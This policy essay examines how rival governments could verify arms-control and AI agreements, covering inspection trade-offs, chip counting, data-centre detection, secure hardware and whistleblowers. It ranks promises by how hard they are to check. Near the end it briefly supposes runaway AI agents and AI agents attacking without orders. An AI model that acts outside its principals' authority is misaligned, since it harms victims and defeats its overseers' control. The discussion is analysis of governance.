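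*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and companies use them. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes other secrets when the technology is widely used. Cyber weapons have both problems, as do drones, modern biotechnology and satellites. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone".

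The main example is the attempt to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the United States could not find a way to prove it was harmless. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration thought they would expose too much about other American systems. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. Technology may not be the only reason there is no cyber treaty, though, since governments' unwillingness to stop spying would also explain it.

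*Steps towards Monitoring Cyberarms Compliance* is more hopeful. It argues that state attacks aim at predictable targets, which defenders can watch, and that attackers must test their tools first because software flaws get repaired, so defenders should see tests before a serious attack. But it assumes that states with political goals won't try hard to hide. Volt Typhoon's five years inside American networks contradict that assumption. A state can also test its tools in private, on a simulated network like the one AISI built for its own tests.

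### The trade-off between openness and safety

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states so often refuse intrusive inspections. Arms races are expensive, and rivals could usually save money by agreeing to keep their arsenals as they are. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why they don't, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it.

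In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. If *d* is the chance of detecting a secret programme, a deal is possible only when

lowest *d* that deters cheating ≤ *d* ≤ highest *d* that is safe for the monitored state

If inspection goes above the upper limit, the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If the lower limit is higher than the upper one, no level of inspection works.

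The lower limit depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, cheating does not pay if

[*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)] × *L* ≥ *s* × *G* − *c*

Here *s* is the chance that the secret programme succeeds before the next check, and *c* is the programme's cost. *L* is what the cheater loses when the deal collapses. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the finished weapon than if caught. The bracket on the left is the chance that the deal collapses, either because the weapon appears or because the other side finds the programme first.

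Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret programme costs 2 points, risks a deal worth 30 points and has a 20 per cent chance of success, which would gain the cheater 100 points. The right side is 0.2 × 100 − 2, or 18. The left side is (0.2 + 0.8*d*) × 30, or 6 + 24*d*. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once *d* reaches 0.5, so the monitoring state needs at least an even chance of finding the programme.

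Suppose also that the monitoring state will keep the deal unless it could gain more than 12 points by exploiting what it has learned. If every 10 percentage points of detection reveal secrets worth 2 points, inspections are safe up to 60 per cent detection, so any level between 50 and 60 per cent works. But if the same inspections reveal secrets worth 4 points, because the weapons are kept beside everything else the inspected state wants to hide, the upper limit falls to 30 per cent. That is below the 50 per cent minimum, so no deal is possible, although both sides would gain from one.

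Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several arms races. Iraq obstructed inspectors even after suspending its weapons programmes, because it thought the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. In the Cold War, most deals between the superpowers covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

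In the 1963 test ban talks, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, partly because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). That summer the two countries agreed to ban every kind of nuclear test except underground ones.

Hacking tools are so easy to hide that detecting cheating would require very intrusive inspections, but they sit on the networks that hold a government's other secrets, so governments can tolerate very little inspection. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It argues that limits on developing superintelligence could survive less favourable conditions. In the model's terms, a state that expects to lose control of such a system has little to gain by cheating.

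### What inspectors could check about AI

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, which is much harder to hide than a file. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at RAND, describes a system in which each side would declare its large groups of chips and what it uses them for. The other side would first check that these declarations are true and the uses allowed, and then that they leave out nothing large. A cheater needs only one gap, so the whole system is about as reliable as its weakest part.

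#### Counting chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of those chips. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and later check a random sample to confirm they are still where their owners say.

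Chips could also help prove where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 methods of this kind and considers the software version of this one close to ready. He cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

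Counting chips reveals few secrets. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates the timing method as not invasive at all. A full count would reveal where a country's data centres are, but Baker and colleagues note that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were.

A cheater could divert chips in transit, or extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to fake the chip's location. The easiest way to cheat would be not to declare chips bought before the count began. Researchers have traced nearly 16 million of the world's about 20 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

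#### Finding and monitoring data centres

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this works reliably for sites with at least about 10,000 H100 chips, which draw 10 megawatts. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. These figures assume that the government isn't trying to hide the site. If it builds underground or disguises the building, Koopmanschap and Barten think it could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. Their 10,000 figure relies on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

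In a data centre that both sides know about, meters record how much power the chips draw, and devices on the cables sample the data passing between chips. The verifier then reruns random pieces of the declared work to see whether the results match. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the hours the chips have worked, too little chip time is left for a large secret training run.

Power meters already exist, but most of the other tools for checking compliance need years of development. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use, but nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to fool it. An operator could disguise forbidden work or exaggerate how much computing the permitted work needs.

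Power readings reveal little, but rerunning the work requires a company to hand over its code and model parameters. Baker and colleagues propose rerunning it in a small computer centre guarded by both sides, which would release little more than a verdict on compliance. Nobody has yet built a centre for this purpose.

#### Secure hardware that reports on its use

The most ambitious proposal, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would put a small secure processor in a sealed case with each AI chip. The processor could certify how much computing the chip had done, or what data had gone into a model, without revealing the model. Forcing the case open would erase the processor's secret keys or disable the chip.

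Neither Washington nor Beijing would trust a processor built by the other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that rivals design one together, or fit two processors, one from each side, whose outputs must match. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand and a cheater had slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). But a cheater might need only one doctored device to smuggle out a finished model, and the same test would have a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it.

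If it worked, a flexHEG would reveal fewer secrets than any other thorough method. But it doesn't exist yet in a form that could withstand a determined government. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such hardware and another four years for enough of it to come into use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic about one version, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips. Baker and colleagues caution that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips.

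#### Inspections

Governments could start physical inspections now. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to detect whether any are removed. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often make up for technology that isn't ready.

Inspections are also the most invasive method. Escorts from the host country accompanied nuclear inspectors, and hosts could cover warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing the design. Data centres could use similar rules, since inspectors can count racks without logging in. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws many parallels between the two fields, but predicts that governments will tolerate less intrusion for AI as long as they consider it a lower security priority.

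A cheater would mostly try to keep inspectors away from the building where the violation is happening. Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about or suspect, and they cannot be everywhere all the time. Short-notice visits help if the host doesn't delay the inspectors at the gate.

#### Whistleblowers and interviews

Large projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose that employees meet foreign verifiers regularly and in private. If everyone attends, the government cannot easily tell who has disclosed anything. Verifiers could offer rewards, and they could keep their questions to a narrow, agreed list to limit the loss of other secrets.

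Such a programme needs no new technology, but nobody knows how well it would work. A government could give the forbidden project to a small, loyal team and watch its members closely. An engineer in China or Russia would also fear punishment much more than one in California would. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

### Training runs and finished models

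These methods could support a limit on large training runs, but much depends on where governments set it. In practice, an H100 chip manages very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A site with 1,000 of them could reach the cap of 10^24 operations in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in about a month, and satellites are unlikely to spot a site that small. Other proposals would set the cap at 10^27. It would take 100,000 chips more than nine months to reach that, and a group that size is hard to conceal.

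A high cap on training compute is much easier to check than a low one, but it also permits more dangerous models. As algorithms improve, governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would make cheating easier to hide. A cheater might also spread one training run across many small sites. Limits on AI research are even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring known chips cannot rule out research in a secret data centre.

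Governments might also be able to check a promise to test models before release. Some chips can run an agreed test on a model without showing the testers its parameters, and AISI has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. Governments would still need proof that the company released the same model that was tested.

Rivals mostly could not verify a ban on using a finished model for hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheap break-ins at AISI used so little computing that the power draw would fall within any power meter's margin of error. A handful of people could run such an operation, so there might be no whistleblower. Baker and colleagues think security features on the chips or devices on the cables might reveal small uses, but this would work only if the model never left monitored hardware, so it would not work for open-weight models.

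Software could instead scan everything that people ask a model to do. That might catch hackers, but a rival who controlled the scanning could read the questions of every ministry and company in the country. Military promises are also hard to check. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) observes that inspecting a data centre would hardly show whether a weapon uses a particular model. It would show even less about whether a human approved the weapon's decisions, the safeguard Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on in Shenzhen.

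### Promises that need little checking

Checking some promises reveals almost no secrets. A government can test whether a rival staffs a hotline by sending a message, as the UN Secretariat does with the contacts in its directory. A promise to warn about a runaway AI agent is somewhat harder to check, since silence could mean that nothing has happened. But if the victim finds the agent and traces it to the rival, the lack of a warning is evidence that the rival broke its promise.

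Other promises are checkable because a breach does visible damage. When hackers blacked out parts of western Ukraine in 2015, the damage was obvious without an inspection. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 relied on this kind of visibility. It banned using chemical and biological weapons in war, which enemies would notice, but not making or storing them. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the victim's own monitoring is good enough, so the attacker doesn't have to open anything to inspection.

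The victim still has to establish who was responsible, which is harder when AI agents attack without orders. Coe and Vaynman note that publishing the proof may also make it harder for a state to catch the next cheater, because it can reveal how the state caught the last one. But a government that wants to accuse a rival of blacking out a city starts with a known event, a date and a damaged system to examine.

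Theft and planted code leave much less evidence. A company may never notice that someone has copied its files, and code hidden in a power grid does nothing until someone activates it. A promise to keep out of the grid is worth more than most, but the defender would not know it had been broken until it found the intruder.

The table ranks the main promises from easiest to hardest to check. The order is a judgement based on this evidence.

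| Promise | What would reveal a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff a hotline or contact point | An unanswered test message | Whoever answers may have no authority |
| Do not attack hospitals or power grids | The damage | Proving who did it |
| Warn about a runaway AI agent | The victim's own records | Works only if the victim finds and traces the agent |
| No training runs above a high cap (10^27 operations) | Chip counts, satellites, inspections | Chips with no known owner |
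| Test models before release | A confidential test on secure chips | The company may release a different model |
| No training runs above a low cap (10^24 operations) | The same methods, plus whistleblowers | Small sites are easy to hide |
| No commercial cyber espionage | Discovery of the theft | Showing which company benefited |
| No hidden code in power grids | Discovery by the defender | May take years; looks like spying |
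| Human involvement in military decisions | Leaks, or an inquiry after an accident | Inspectors cannot see who decided |
| No hacking with finished AI models | A traced intrusion | Needs few chips and few people |
| No stockpiling of hacking tools | Almost nothing short of a leak | Inspection would expose whole networks |
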